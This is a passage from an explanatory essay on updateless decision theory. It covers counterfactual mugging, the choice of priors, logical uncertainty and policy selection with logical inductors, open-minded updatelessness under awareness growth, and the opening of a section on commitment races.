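This holds for any *r* below about 0.99999, so an agent that is 99.9% sure it is dealing with a swindler should still pay. If the prize were $20, a fair game would be worth only $7.50 to a payer, and the agent should refuse once *r* exceeds 0.6. A swindler who never has to pay out can promise any prize, so agents are easy to cheat unless they treat large promises as a sign of fraud. Nesov avoids this problem by stipulating that the agent knows the predictor is honest. When a reader posted the same demand under the essay in the predictor's name, another reader replied that they didn't believe it.

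Barnett's answer also seems to conflict with his own rule that an agent should not condition on what it has observed about events after its policy took physical form. The psychologist's decision to keep tossing is one of those events. If the agent must ignore that decision, it is hard to see how it can treat the rigged game as a different problem.

The agent can do so by making its policy depend on what it finds out. Suppose half of all psychologists use the trick, and the agent always discovers which kind it faces before deciding. Its best policy is to pay in a fair game and refuse in a rigged one. Honest psychologists forecast only what it would do in a fair game, so refusing in a rigged game costs it nothing. The agent acts on its discovery without updating on it, but it has to know what each kind of psychologist does.

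Adding one more coin toss changes the answer again. Suppose a psychologist tosses a coin to decide which game to run. If it lands heads, he runs the rigged game. If it lands tails, he pays $1,000,000 if he predicts that the agent would have paid in the rigged game, even knowing it was rigged. The policy of paying is once more worth $499,997.50, so UDT pays. The stopping rule was previously part of the game's rules, but now it is the result of a toss. So whether a fact counts as a rule can depend on how much of the history the description includes.

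### A rival predictor

Another of Nesov's readers imagines a rival predictor who rewards refusers. The rival asks for nothing. It works out what the agent would do if the original predictor asked for money after heads, and pays $1,000,000 if the agent would refuse. Suppose the agent will meet exactly one of the two, and that *p* is the prior probability of meeting the rival. The policies are then worth:

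paying: (1 − *p*) × $499,997.50

refusing: *p* × $1,000,000

Paying is better if *p* is below 499,997.50 ÷ 1,499,997.50, which is just under one third. The threshold is lower than one half because the rival always rewards refusers, whereas the original predictor rewards payers only after tails. With Nesov's own stakes of $100 and $10,000, the threshold is 99/299, or about 33%. A commenter on the essay calculated 9/29 by mistakenly treating the prize as ten times the payment instead of a hundred times.

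Now suppose *p* is 1/2, and the original predictor turns up, shows the agent that the coin landed heads and asks for $5. The agent can now be sure that it will not meet the rival. Whether it should pay depends on how much of this it sets aside:

| Facts set aside | Value of paying minus value of refusing |
|---|---|
| none | −$5 |
| the result of the toss | +$499,997.50 |
| the result of the toss and which predictor it met | −$250,001.25 |

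The usual conclusion that UDT pays comes from the middle row, where the predictor's identity is a fixed part of the problem. But UDT sets aside everything the agent has observed, so the last row applies to an agent whose prior includes the rival.

If UDT's prior gives the rival enough weight, refusing becomes the best policy, so the rival does not show that UDT recommends bad policies. Only a rival that the prior omits or underrates can make the agent lose unexpectedly, by withholding the million because the agent would have paid. David Lewis makes a similar point about EDT in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He considers a predictor who openly rewards whichever choice is irrational by EDT's standards, and says the story contradicts itself, because once the predictor has convincingly announced a reward for a choice, that choice is rational by EDT's standards.

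Defenders of the usual verdict can say that nobody mentioned a rival. One reply in *Does UDT really get counter factually mugged* is that people who pose thought experiments normally specify the agent's prior. Another is that thought experiments test particular features of a decision theory, so if rivals interfere with the test, we should change the experiment. This is reasonable for a test, since the standard case still shows how UDT weighs heads against tails, but it doesn't settle whether an agent outside the thought experiment should pay.

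The first reply is that such an agent could use a broad prior such as the *universal prior*, which gives more weight to worlds that shorter computer programs can generate. According to this reply, the original predictor is more likely than the rival under such a prior. One reason to expect this is that a program for the rival must also describe the offer the rival reacts to. Each extra binary digit halves a program's weight, so ten extra digits would make the rival about a thousandth as likely as the original.

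Nesov's readers also suggest that rival predictors cancel out. For every predictor who rewards would-be refusers, there might be another who rewards would-be payers. If the two are equally likely and offer equal rewards, paying is best as long as the original predictor has any chance of existing. But their probabilities must be nearly equal. If the original has a prior probability of one in a million, refusing becomes the better policy once the probability of the predictor who rewards refusers exceeds that of the one who rewards payers by about one in two million. Having no reason to favour either is weak evidence that their probabilities are that close.

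### What the wording of a problem settles

Readers of a decision problem usually infer from its wording which facts belong to the rules. Leong gives examples in *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention*. If readers are told only that the box in front of the agent contains $1 million, this could be a fact about every case the agent should consider, or only about the present one. If they are told that the box contains either $0 or $1 million, and that in this case it contains $1 million, the ambiguity largely disappears, because there would be no need to mention $0 unless the agent was meant to consider an empty box too.

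The two readings lead to opposite choices in version A of the transparent problem with a perfect predictor. If the large box is full in every case, the agent should take both boxes. If it is full only in this case, the agent should take only the large box, because a two-boxer would have found it empty.

Leong finds a similar contrast in statements about accuracy. "Omega is a perfect predictor" suggests that Omega would be right whatever the agent chose. Learning from an infallible source that Omega will predict this choice correctly might tell the agent only about what actually happens. An agent that is going to take one box could then imagine taking both with the prediction unchanged and therefore wrong. The word "always" and the phrase "the game works as follows" also suggest a fixed rule, since puzzles are usually about winning within rules that don't change with the player's choice.

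Leong thinks these cues count against his earlier proposal that the agent should erase certain facts. Either the wording already shows which facts hold in every case, so nothing needs to be erased, or the problem is ambiguous and the reader has to choose an interpretation. In *Transparent Newcomb’s Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, he calls that choice "a matter of social convention and not mathematics".

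A reader objected that there is only one world and that possibilities exist only in the mind, so the paired statements mean the same thing. Leong largely shares the intuition that there is only one world, but thinks people can still construct a meaningful, though not unique, notion of what could have happened.

Evidence about how a game works would count against extending his claim from texts to the games themselves. Convention can settle which game an ambiguous text describes, but not which policy earns more in that game. Suppose a thousand agents play version A, and those who would take both boxes if they saw the box was full hardly ever find it full. The contents then vary with the agent's policy, whatever anyone says about the box. Agreeing to call the coin fair also wouldn't make paying profitable in the rigged game.

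Nesov, however, stipulates that his coin is deterministic, so replaying the same toss would give the same result. The odds of 1/2 must then come from other tosses or from someone's ignorance before this one, and the coin's mechanism does not determine which to use. Leong's claim is stronger here, but the agent must still choose a prior, and a convention among puzzle-setters is a poor basis for that choice.

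### Where the prior comes from

Two agents could have the same beliefs today and differ only in their priors. Both are certain that they have met the original predictor, that the coin landed heads and that the rival will not appear, but the first agent's prior gave the rival a probability of 10% and the second's gave it 50%. Paying is the better policy by $349,997.75 under the first prior, and refusing is better by $250,001.25 under the second. Under UDT, the first agent should therefore pay and the second should refuse, while under CDT and EDT both should refuse.

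We can apply CDT and EDT knowing only these agents' present beliefs, desires and options, but applying UDT requires priors, which these do not include. Learning that the agents' present beliefs were calibrated would not tell us the priors either, because both agents are right about the situation they are in.

The agent's prior could come from the odds stated in the problem, which Barnett's rule uses. Those odds are enough for a coin, but Nesov's problem doesn't give the odds of meeting this predictor rather than another. The agent also learned the rules and the result together, so it never knew the rules without knowing the result. A theorist has to construct the state of mind that supports paying, in which the agent is certain of the predictor but uncertain about the coin. UDT's formula gives no reason to prefer this state to one in which the agent is uncertain about the predictor too.

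The agent's own earlier beliefs are another possible source, but it may never have thought about predictors before. The universal prior at least covers every world a program can generate. But a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, so the weights depend on the choice of language. That choice could easily create the kind of small imbalance between rivals that reverses the verdict.

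Priors still matter under CDT and EDT, because an agent's present beliefs depend partly on what it believed before the evidence came in, and unreasonable priors can still distort them. But an agent using either theory can start from its present beliefs, which evidence has had a chance to correct, without reconstructing its priors.

### When the prior is badly wrong

In ordinary cases such as Dai's urn, UDT gives the same answers as updating, so a poor prior is often no worse for UDT than for other theories. A poor prior causes UDT special trouble when the outcome in a world the agent has ruled out depends on what the agent would do in this one.

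Suppose an agent finds $10 in the street. Its prior gave a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a world ruled by a god who pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would leave the money lying there if there were no god. In every other world, the agent finds the $10. It has since established beyond doubt that there is no god. CDT and EDT tell it to take the money, but by the prior the policies are worth:

leaving it: 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000

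taking it: 0.999 × $10 = $9.99

A UDT agent therefore leaves the $10 behind, and no further evidence can change its choice. In the discussion of *In defense of open minded UDT*, the general worry is that a broad prior would probably make a UDT agent obey "random imperatives from imaginary Gods". One participant answers that ordinary Bayesian agents have the same problem. A Bayesian agent might give a high prior probability to a god who never intervenes in the world but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and so go without apples all its life. The participant asks why reasonable priors would not solve the problem for both kinds of agent.

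The comparison holds for gods who leave no evidence, since neither agent can learn that they don't exist. It fails for the god in the street example, whom the agent has already ruled out. An agent that updates can recover from that mistake in its prior, while an updateless one keeps using the mistaken prior to choose policies. UDT therefore needs a prior that is reasonable from the start. The agent can't detect a bad prior by checking its ranking of policies, because the ranking never changes.

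One remedy is to let the agent learn for a while and then use its current beliefs as the prior for later choices. This again sets the cut-off at the agent's present beliefs. The god in the example stops mattering once its probability falls below about 1 in 100,000.

This remedy assumes that the agent's prior gave the truth some probability. Suppose the prior gives zero probability to every world with a predictor, but a predictor nevertheless asks for $5. Paying and refusing both add nothing to the value of any policy, so UDT can't choose between them. Conditioning on the request doesn't help, because that would mean dividing by zero. The agent would have to revise the prior itself to give some probability to worlds with a predictor.

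## Setting aside mathematical knowledge

An agent has to look at a coin to learn how it landed, but it can settle some questions just by thinking. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) applies his puzzle to such questions by replacing the coin with a digit of pi. The stakes here are smaller than before, to keep the sums simple. If the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is even, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it is odd, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid had the digit been even.

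The digit is 8, so an agent that has worked this out expects to lose $10 by paying. An agent that has not worked it out, and thinks even and odd are equally likely, values the policy of paying at 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. The game looks just like the ordinary one, and Nesov thinks the two are essentially the same. He wants to dispel the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a mathematical truth could not have been otherwise. However, UDT needs more than its usual formula to recommend paying here.

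### Why the usual method fails

Standard probability theory gives a probability of 1 to everything that follows logically from the axioms. The digits of pi follow from its definition, so a standard prior gives "the 10,000th digit is even" a probability of 1 before the agent has observed anything. Under that prior, the policy of paying is worth −$10, so UDT refuses to pay. The agent can't recover its ignorance by setting observations aside, because it never observed the digit.

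The prior must therefore allow for *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about claims that enough reasoning would settle. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal mathematical language and refines these probabilities as it runs. It works like a market in which simple programs bet on mathematical statements and the prices serve as probabilities. An algorithm is a *logical inductor* if, roughly, no program that works within a time limit can make unlimited profits in this market while risking only a limited sum. If *n* is too large for a logical inductor to calculate the *n*th digit of pi, it comes to give "the *n*th digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%.

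The predictor can't work out from probabilities alone what the agent would have done if the digit had been different. Unlike a world where the coin landed tails, a world with a different 10,000th digit of pi is inconsistent. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so one could prove both that the agent pays in such a world and that it refuses. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call impossible suppositions like this one *counterpossibles* and argue that decision theory needs an account of them.

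Nesov suggests that the predictor could alter the agent's program. Suppose the game uses the 10,001st digit, which is 5. The program contains a routine that calculates the digit and a line that pays if the result is even. To find out what the agent would do if the digit were even, the predictor replaces the routine's result with "even" and runs the altered program. The altered program differs from the original but contains no contradiction.

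One reader asked what the predictor would do if the game depended on whether 1 is even, and concluded that such questions have no objective answer because the result depends on how the predictor happens to alter the program. Nesov replied that a digit of pi is easier to isolate because it affects little else that the agent knows. But an agent might calculate even a digit of pi in several ways, some of them hard to recognize in its code. The predictor could then make different predictions for two agents that always act the same way, which would make the game unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard.

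A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* raises a related problem. Suppose the digit is odd and the agent always checks it. It makes no sense to ask what the agent would do after verifying that the digit was even, because a sound check would show that it was odd. The predictor could instead ask what the agent would do if someone told it that the digit was even, but an agent that can check would notice the lie.

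The game is well defined if the predictor also makes its forecast while ignorant of the digit. On Monday, neither the predictor nor the agent can calculate the digit, and the predictor estimates the probability *q* that the agent will pay on Friday if the digit is even. By Friday, both can calculate the digit. If it is even, the predictor asks for $10, and if it is odd, the predictor pays $100 with probability *q*. Since *q* is an ordinary conditional probability, nobody has to simulate an impossible world. If the predictor can foresee the agent's policy, a policy of paying has an expected value of $45 on Monday. An agent that had to write its program that day would want the program to pay on Friday, even after seeing a proof that the digit is even.

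### Letting an early stage choose

Choosing by Monday's beliefs is like choosing from a cut-off point in time, except that the cut-off is a stage in the agent's own calculation. Scott Garrabrant's *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) explains why this is harder than setting observations aside. Theorists have defined UDT for simple models in which the agent knows all of logic from the start and learns only from observation, so it can list all its acts in advance.

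When an agent learns mathematics, its later selves are cleverer than it is now. The agent can't list an act for everything they might calculate, so it has to choose a program for them to run, even though it can't foresee everything the program will do. Garrabrant compares this to a person directing an AI system more capable than they are. He calls the general problem of how a limited agent can get a more powerful one to act on its behalf *robust delegation*.

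Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes a way to do this with a logical inductor. Let *n* be the stage of calculation the agent will have reached when it acts, and let *m* be a much earlier stage, such as the logarithm of *n*. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the inductor to stage *m*.
2. It considers a list of policies, each of which is a program that takes the inductor's beliefs at stage *n* and returns an act.
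3. It uses its beliefs at stage *m* to estimate the expected utility of adopting each policy, and selects the best.
4. It runs the inductor on to stage *n*, gives the resulting beliefs to the selected policy and does what the policy returns.

In symbols, with E*ₘ* for expected value by the beliefs at stage *m*:

selected policy: the π that maximizes E*ₘ*(U | policy = π)

act: what the selected policy returns, given the beliefs at stage *n*

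One policy on the list might be to take whichever action is best according to the agent's later beliefs, which is the same as updating as usual. Another might be to pay when asked, whatever the digit is. The agent sometimes picks a policy at random to learn what the others would lead to.

At stage *m*, the agent hasn't found out which parity is impossible, so it can evaluate both cases with ordinary conditional probabilities and needs no separate theory of counterpossibles. Demski concludes in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* that each stage of calculation gives a different picture of what depends on the agent's choice, and that none of them is uniquely correct.

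The agent learns to pay in the digit game if the digit is too hard to calculate by stage *m*. It also refuses to pay in XOR blackmail. *Agent Simulates Predictor* is the opaque version of Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has less computing power than the agent. By stage *n*, the agent can calculate the forecast, so it knows what the closed box contains. An agent that chose at that stage would take both boxes and find the closed one empty. But if the predictor can follow the agent's reasoning at stage *m*, the forecast depends on the policy the agent selects then. The agent therefore selects one-boxing and gets the million.

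The method can't set aside something the agent has known from the beginning. Demski imagines a creator who runs an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent loses something by planting them, but that is better for it than never existing. At an early stage, when the agent doesn't know whether it exists, it would choose to plant them. But if its starting axioms imply that it exists, no stage is early enough for it to be unsure, so it has no reason to plant them.

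### Too early or too late

A second game shows how an early stage can choose badly. The predictor looks at the same digit of pi but asks for $10 unless it is a 7. If it is a 7, the predictor gives $50 to an agent that would have paid otherwise. Consider three stages of calculation:

- At the early stage, the agent has hardly thought about pi and gives every claim it hasn't examined a probability of 1/2.
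- At the middle stage, it has learned that each digit turns up about a tenth of the time, but it hasn't calculated this one.
- At the late stage, it knows that the digit is 8.

| Stage that chooses | Value of paying in the even-or-odd game | Value of paying in the sevens game |
|---|---|---|
| Early | +$45 | +$20 |
| Middle | +$45 | −$4 |
| Late | −$10 | −$10 |

An agent that uses its beliefs from the early stage pays in both games, although the second is a bad bet at the true frequency of sevens. If it uses its beliefs from the late stage, it refuses in both. It pays in the first game and refuses in the second only if it uses its beliefs from the middle stage. A real logical inductor could do worse at its early stage than this agent does, because its first beliefs can be almost anything.

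No fixed stage is right for every digit. If the predictor used the second decimal digit of pi, which is 4, the agent would probably know it by the middle stage and refuse to pay. It would pay only if it chose its policy earlier, when it would also accept bad bets like the sevens game. Demski regards this as a real trade-off and calls his method "a dirty trick" because it offers no principle for choosing *m*. His results also cover only the agent's long-run behavior, and with a smaller *m* the agent takes longer to reach sensible policies.

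Richard Ngo suggested in a comment that an even earlier stage could decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on the problem, replied that extra stages help in some cases but the earliest stage can still make silly decisions. He considers the general problem unsolvable because an agent can know which information to use only if it has thought about it at length, and so learned too much, or if it started with a lucky prior.

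At the early stage, the agent could do better by choosing a more patient policy, such as "find out how often sevens occur, then decide by those odds, whatever this digit is". To see why, it has to recognize that its probability of 1/2 is only a guess. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski says early beliefs must at least reflect how poor they are, but logical induction guarantees almost nothing about them. An agent can also be too patient. According to *UDT1.01*, logical inductors come to favour thinking longer before they decide, under certain assumptions, because a later choice can take more into account. In the digit game, an agent that put off its whole decision would learn the digit and refuse.

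Choosing an earlier stage does not help at all in a problem called *Troll Bridge*. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 5 for staying where it is. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, if and only if the agent crosses as a random experiment. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing yields 0. It would then cross only as an experiment, so the troll would blow up the bridge and crossing would yield 0. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this claim is provable, it is true" can also prove the claim. So the agent proves that crossing yields 0 and stays put, even though crossing deliberately would have been safe.

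A smaller *m* only delays this, because *m* grows with *n* and the agent eventually finds the proof. Demski had not checked the argument in detail when he published it, and Paul Christiano doubted it in a comment.

By 2019, Demski was less sure that an agent should set aside mathematical knowledge. He still thought it should set aside observations, but he was uncomfortable treating the two so differently. He suggested that an agent might learn from experience when to act like an updateless one, without starting from a fixed prior. Soto raises a broader doubt in the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). He thinks updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they can get stuck with bad priors and fail to coordinate with one another.

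### Choosing which ignorant agent to obey

Nesov has since described the problem as a choice of whom to obey. Pure UDT leaves no choice about how much to ignore, because the agent picks its policy from a position of maximal ignorance. In practice, an agent that ignorant can't work out the best policy or even write it down, so it has to ignore less and decide how much less. Nesov points out that an agent that forgot a fact would become a different, more ignorant agent. It can instead obey that agent's decision while keeping what it knows. Nesov calls this forgetting, though the agent only sets the fact aside.

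In the even-or-odd game, an agent that knows the digit is 8 can obey the early stage, the middle stage or only itself. Nesov says it should not base this choice on what each would decide. If it looked at their decisions first, it would see that paying costs $10 and obey whichever one told it to refuse. He likens this to trade between agents that cannot affect each other. The agent facing an even digit and the one that would have faced an odd digit both accept the same authority, which gives them a policy that serves them jointly. That authority could be a moral principle, as long as it can be expressed as an agent that makes decisions.

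An agent that forgets too much may lose track of what it wants as well as how to get it. Someone who wants to protect a house from termites can't rely on a policy chosen at a stage of thought that had no concept of a house. In reply to Ngo, Demski warned that an agent that sets too much aside may also hand control to beings that don't exist, much as the finder of the $10 obeyed an imaginary god. Ignorance also causes problems between agents, because two agents that each try to fix a policy before learning what the other will do end up in what Demski calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

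An agent that forgets too little refuses in the digit game and gives up a policy that was worth $45. Nesov thinks even UDT may forget too little, because it keeps the agent's original preferences. Versions of the agent that want somewhat different things might need a common authority that has forgotten those preferences, and perhaps the laws of their world too. Each version would still have to judge, from the kind of agent this authority is, that obeying it is a good idea.

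This account explains what an agent decides when it sets a fact aside, but it doesn't give a reason to pay. Someone who refuses to pay after heads because they think only the actual world matters can, for the same reason, refuse to follow the policy chosen by an agent that hasn't yet calculated the digit.

### What has been proved and what is still conjecture

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) contains the clearest formal results, presented as mathematical sketches, on when an agent would have no wish to rewrite itself. An agent using UDT1.1, which compares whole policies, never strictly prefers to rewrite itself if the problem is fair. This is because, for any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same outward behavior without the rewriting, and in a fair problem both have the same expected utility.

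This proof assumes an agent that can choose its whole policy in one enormous calculation. Demski and colleagues therefore prove a similar result for Dai's original formula, which picks one output at a time. The agent needs to know that it will choose by the same formula later, but not what it will choose. It must also estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. An online draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, claims to remove this kind of requirement by making the agent explore its environment.

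None of the theorems in *Understanding Trust* shows how to build an updateless agent that is uncertain about mathematics. For that, Demski and colleagues offer a principle and some conjectures. They illustrate the principle with a coin whose bias is unknown, every bias being equally likely by the prior. The predictor asks for $10 after heads and gives would-be payers $100 after tails. Suppose the agent first sees ten demonstration tosses, all of them heads, which raise the probability of heads on the final toss to 11/12. The right policy depends on how the predictor makes its forecast:

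- If the predictor asks only what the agent would do after seeing those ten heads, paying is worth (1/12) × $100 − (11/12) × $10, or about −$0.83. The agent should refuse, as it should whenever the probability of heads is above 10/11.
- If the predictor averages over everything the agent might have seen in the demonstration, the agent should pay whatever it saw.

In both cases, UDT uses the demonstration exactly when the predictor takes it as given in making the forecast. The same principle would select the middle stage in both digit games. If the predictor knows on Monday how often each digit occurs but not what this digit is, the agent should use the frequencies and set the digit aside. This gives the agent a reason to stop at that stage, which the choice of *m* could not do.

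Demski and colleagues do not yet know how to make a logical inductor reason in this way. One obstacle is defining what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. They propose treating all of the agent's beliefs at each stage as its observation. But a statement listing all these beliefs is far longer than any statement the inductor has assigned a probability to so far, so the agent can't weigh the possible observations.

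Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that assigns probabilities to these long statements. Each change in its beliefs then amounts to conditioning on a description of its new beliefs. Demski and colleagues conjecture that, with a few further constraints, this would let a version of Dai's original formula work under mathematical uncertainty. Eisenstat's conditions are still too weak, because an inductor can satisfy them while being certain that its beliefs will never change. It would then have given any change a probability of zero.

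## Learning of possibilities one had not considered

So far, every fact that an agent might set aside has settled a question it had already considered, such as whether the coin landed heads or tails, or whether the digit was even or odd. Sometimes an agent instead learns of a possibility it had not considered, like a player who learns of an extra rule halfway through a board game. Philosophers call this *awareness growth*.

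Conditioning can't handle learning of a possibility one had not considered, because anything with a prior probability of zero stays at zero. If Ann is certain that tomorrow will be either rainy or sunny, and it then occurs to her that it might be misty, she needs a new set of probabilities over a longer list of possibilities.

An updateless agent has a further problem, because it ranks policies using a prior that did not include the possibility the agent has just discovered.

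### Asking what the prior should have been

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) distinguishes two ways of responding. A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the discovery and keeps its old policy. It never changes its plans, but its policy may rest on a serious omission. If a newly discovered rule forbids the move that the policy prescribes, the agent also needs a fallback, such as the most similar policy that the rules allow.

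An *open-minded* agent asks what prior it should have had at "time 0", given everything it is now aware of. Time 0 is the standpoint from which the agent decided to become updateless. The agent then follows the policy that is best by the revised prior, among those consistent with what it has already done.

Revising the prior in this way differs from conditioning. Suppose an agent in counterfactual mugging has just seen the coin land heads when it realizes that some predictors never hand over the prize. It adds lying predictors to its prior, with whatever probability they should have had, and recalculates the value of paying. Heads and tails each still have probability 1/2, because the agent has not conditioned on the toss.

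### A game of Chicken

Macé and colleagues work through a game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or "dare" (drive straight on). Alice's opponent is a predictor who moves first, knowing how she would reply to each move. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare and crash. A normal predictor dares if Alice would swerve in reply, and swerves if she would dare.

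Once the predictor has dared, Alice does better by swerving. But if her policy is to swerve when the predictor dares, a normal predictor will always dare. As in version B of the transparent Newcomb problem, she gains by being willing to take a loss in a situation that her willingness makes unlikely.

There may also be "crazy" predictors, who dare whatever Alice would do. The label covers those who dare by mistake as well as those who like crashing. Let *p* be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy. Alice's two serious options are then worth:

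always daring: (1 − *p*) × 0 + *p* × (−10) = −10*p*

swerving if the predictor dares: −1, because both kinds of predictor dare

She should swerve when dared if *p* is above 1/10, and always dare if it is lower. An updateful Alice would swerve when dared whatever *p* was, so she would always get −1.

Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. Under her prior, always daring is worth 0, so she adopts that policy. Then the predictor dares, which her prior had ruled out, and the idea of a crazy predictor occurs to her. A closed-minded Alice dares anyway, while an open-minded one asks what *p* should have been. If she gives equal probability to every hypothesis she is aware of, *p* is 1/2, always daring is worth −5, and she swerves. Macé and colleagues call this way of setting *p* unrealistic and suggest she might instead consider what kinds of evolution could have shaped her opponents'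 reasoning. If that led her to a *p* of 1/20, always daring would be worth −0.5 and she would keep to that policy.

That second answer is hard to accept. A normal predictor would have foreseen that she would dare, and would have swerved. This one dared, so if she dares too, it must be crazy, and she will crash. Like the agent who takes the box with the bomb in it, she follows a policy that does well on average but ruins her in this case. Seeing the predictor dare made her consider crazy predictors, but it didn't raise their probability in the calculation she acts on. Open-mindedness adds a possibility that the prior left out, but she still chooses by the prior, and anyone who objects to that will object here too.

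What Alice adds to her list also depends on which possibilities occur to her. Macé and colleagues mention that she might instead conclude that the predictor really swerved and her senses deceived her, in which case she would lose nothing by daring.

### Exploiting an open mind

Alice's reply to a dare now depends on whether she has thought of crazy predictors, so a normal predictor can gain by making her think of them. If her revised *p* is above 1/10, the predictor foresees that the idea will make her swerve, so it dares in order to give her the idea. The open-minded Alice then gets −1 against this predictor, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0.

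Macé and colleagues call an agent *exploitable* if an adversary's best policy is to widen the agent's awareness, and the policies the agent then prefers do worse against that adversary than the ones it preferred before. The agent makes both assessments with its wider awareness.

With a revised *p* of 1/2, Alice's options are:

| Policy once she is aware of both kinds | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average by the revised prior |
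|---|---|---|---|
| Keep daring | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Swerve when dared | −1 | −1 | −1 |

She can't tell the two predictors apart when they dare, so she has to give both the same reply. But she needs to dare to protect herself from the normal one and swerve to be safe from the crazy one. If *p* is above 1/10, daring, the policy that prevents exploitation, is therefore worse by the revised prior than swerving, which allows it.

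Macé and colleagues define a version of open-mindedness for each goal:

- An agent that follows the **ex-ante optimal** version always adopts the best available policy by its revised prior, even if this lets others exploit it.
- An agent that follows the **unexploitable** version does the same unless changing its policy would make it exploitable. It then accepts only policies that it found acceptable before its awareness grew.

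In the first version in the table, Alice swerves and gets −1 on average, while in the second she dares and gets −5. Macé and colleagues prefer the first because they think the second gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. If Alice endorses her revised prior, the −1 already includes her losses to normal predictors. Had she known about crazy predictors from the beginning and given them the same probability, she would also have swerved, and normal predictors would have exploited her in the same way.

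A rival might still behave in ways nobody had imagined in order to put new possibilities into other agents' priors. How much the rival gains depends on the probability those agents think they should have assigned to those possibilities. If Alice decides she should have assigned 1/20, a normal predictor who dares in order to frighten her ends up in a crash.

An open-minded agent may also have reasons to become permanently closed-minded. Macé and colleagues list three: open-mindedness might take too much computation, it might lead to beliefs or preferences that the agent now rejects, or others might respond better to a closed-minded agent, for example because a policy that never changes is easier to predict and so may be a more effective commitment.

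### Setting the new probabilities

Alice's choice depends entirely on her revised *p*, and open-mindedness by itself doesn't say how to set it. The best-known rule for awareness growth is *reverse Bayesianism*, which Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø named. It tells the agent to keep the ratios between the probabilities of things it was already aware of. With P for its probabilities before the discovery and P⁺ for those afterwards, the rule is:

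P(*A*) ÷ P(*B*) = P⁺(*A*) ÷ P⁺(*B*)

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, explains the rule with a weather example from the philosopher Richard Bradley. Someone gives cold rain a probability of 0.4 and cold snow a probability of 0.1, then realizes that it might be misty instead. If they give mist a probability of 0.2, cold rain falls to 0.32 and cold snow to 0.08, which keeps the ratio at 4 to 1. This is an *expansion*, because the new possibility is incompatible with the old ones. In a *refinement*, the person divides an old possibility, such as cold weather into humid and dry cold weather, and its total probability stays the same.

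The rule doesn't help Alice. It doesn't directly constrain the probability of the new possibility, and she had only one hypothesis about the predictor, so she has no ratio to preserve. Any *p* below 1 therefore satisfies the rule.

The rule can go wrong even where there are ratios to preserve, because, as Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson point out, a new possibility may bear on how the old ones compare. Suppose a friend is late, and traffic and oversleeping seem equally likely explanations. If you then realise that the clocks may have gone forward overnight, oversleeping should seem more likely than traffic. Steele and Stefánsson therefore apply the rule to two old possibilities only if the new one is evidentially irrelevant to the comparison. It is irrelevant if both old possibilities are incompatible with it, or if supposing it true would leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged.

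Mahtani argues that no such restriction will work, using two examples with the same structure. In the first, a guest at Bob's flat hears someone singing in the shower. The guest knows that Bob is a tenant and that his landlord also lives there, and gives each a probability of 0.5 of being the singer. "The singer is a tenant" therefore also has a probability of 0.5. The guest then realizes that there may be another tenant. Unrestricted reverse Bayesianism would keep "Bob" and "a tenant" equally likely, so the other tenant would have a probability of 0. The restricted rule keeps only the ratio of Bob's probability to the landlord's, so the guest can give each of them 0.4 and the other tenant 0.2, which seems right.

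In the second example, someone is about to watch a fair coin toss and believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so they give heads and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each. They then realize that some coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. Heads and "lion" are both incompatible with Stonehenge, just as Bob and the landlord are with the other tenant, so the restricted rule keeps them equal. If Stonehenge gets 0.1, both must drop to 0.45. But the coin is still fair, so the sensible answer is to leave heads at 0.5 and lower "lion" to 0.4. Mahtani concludes that the right probabilities depend on the attitudes a person was already disposed to have towards possibilities they hadn't thought of.

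Other philosophers see no need for a new rule. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) argues that ordinary Bayesian theory can treat awareness growth as refinement, in which the agent becomes able to tell apart cases it had lumped together. De Canson rejects critics' argument that this requires a catch-all, such as "something I haven't thought of", and that catch-alls are defective.

If Alice had started with a catch-all, say a probability of 5% that the predictor was of some unknown kind, and the probability of crazy predictors had to come out of that 5%, *p* would stay below 1/10 and she would keep daring. But an open-minded agent asks what its prior *should* have been, and may decide that 5% was too low. In the discussion of *In defense of open minded UDT*, one of the three proposers adds that they also meant agents to revise their priors after thinking harder about how to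 set them.

### Commitment races

An agent that had longer to think before committing would discover fewer new possibilities afterwards. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) explains why it might commit early anyway. If two ordinary drivers play Chicken, the first to throw their steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver sees this and has to swerve. The driver who swerves would have done better if the rival had known in advance that nobody would be looking. Knowing about a rival's commitment can therefore be a disadvantage, and each driver wants to commit before learning what the other has done.

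Kokotajlo writes about agents that care only about the consequences of their acts. He calls them bullies because they make threats whenever threats are likely to work, and cowards because they give in to credible ones. They race to commit first, but the order need not be chronological. An agent "moves first" if its rival learns of its commitment, perhaps just by reasoning about it, before the rival has decided.

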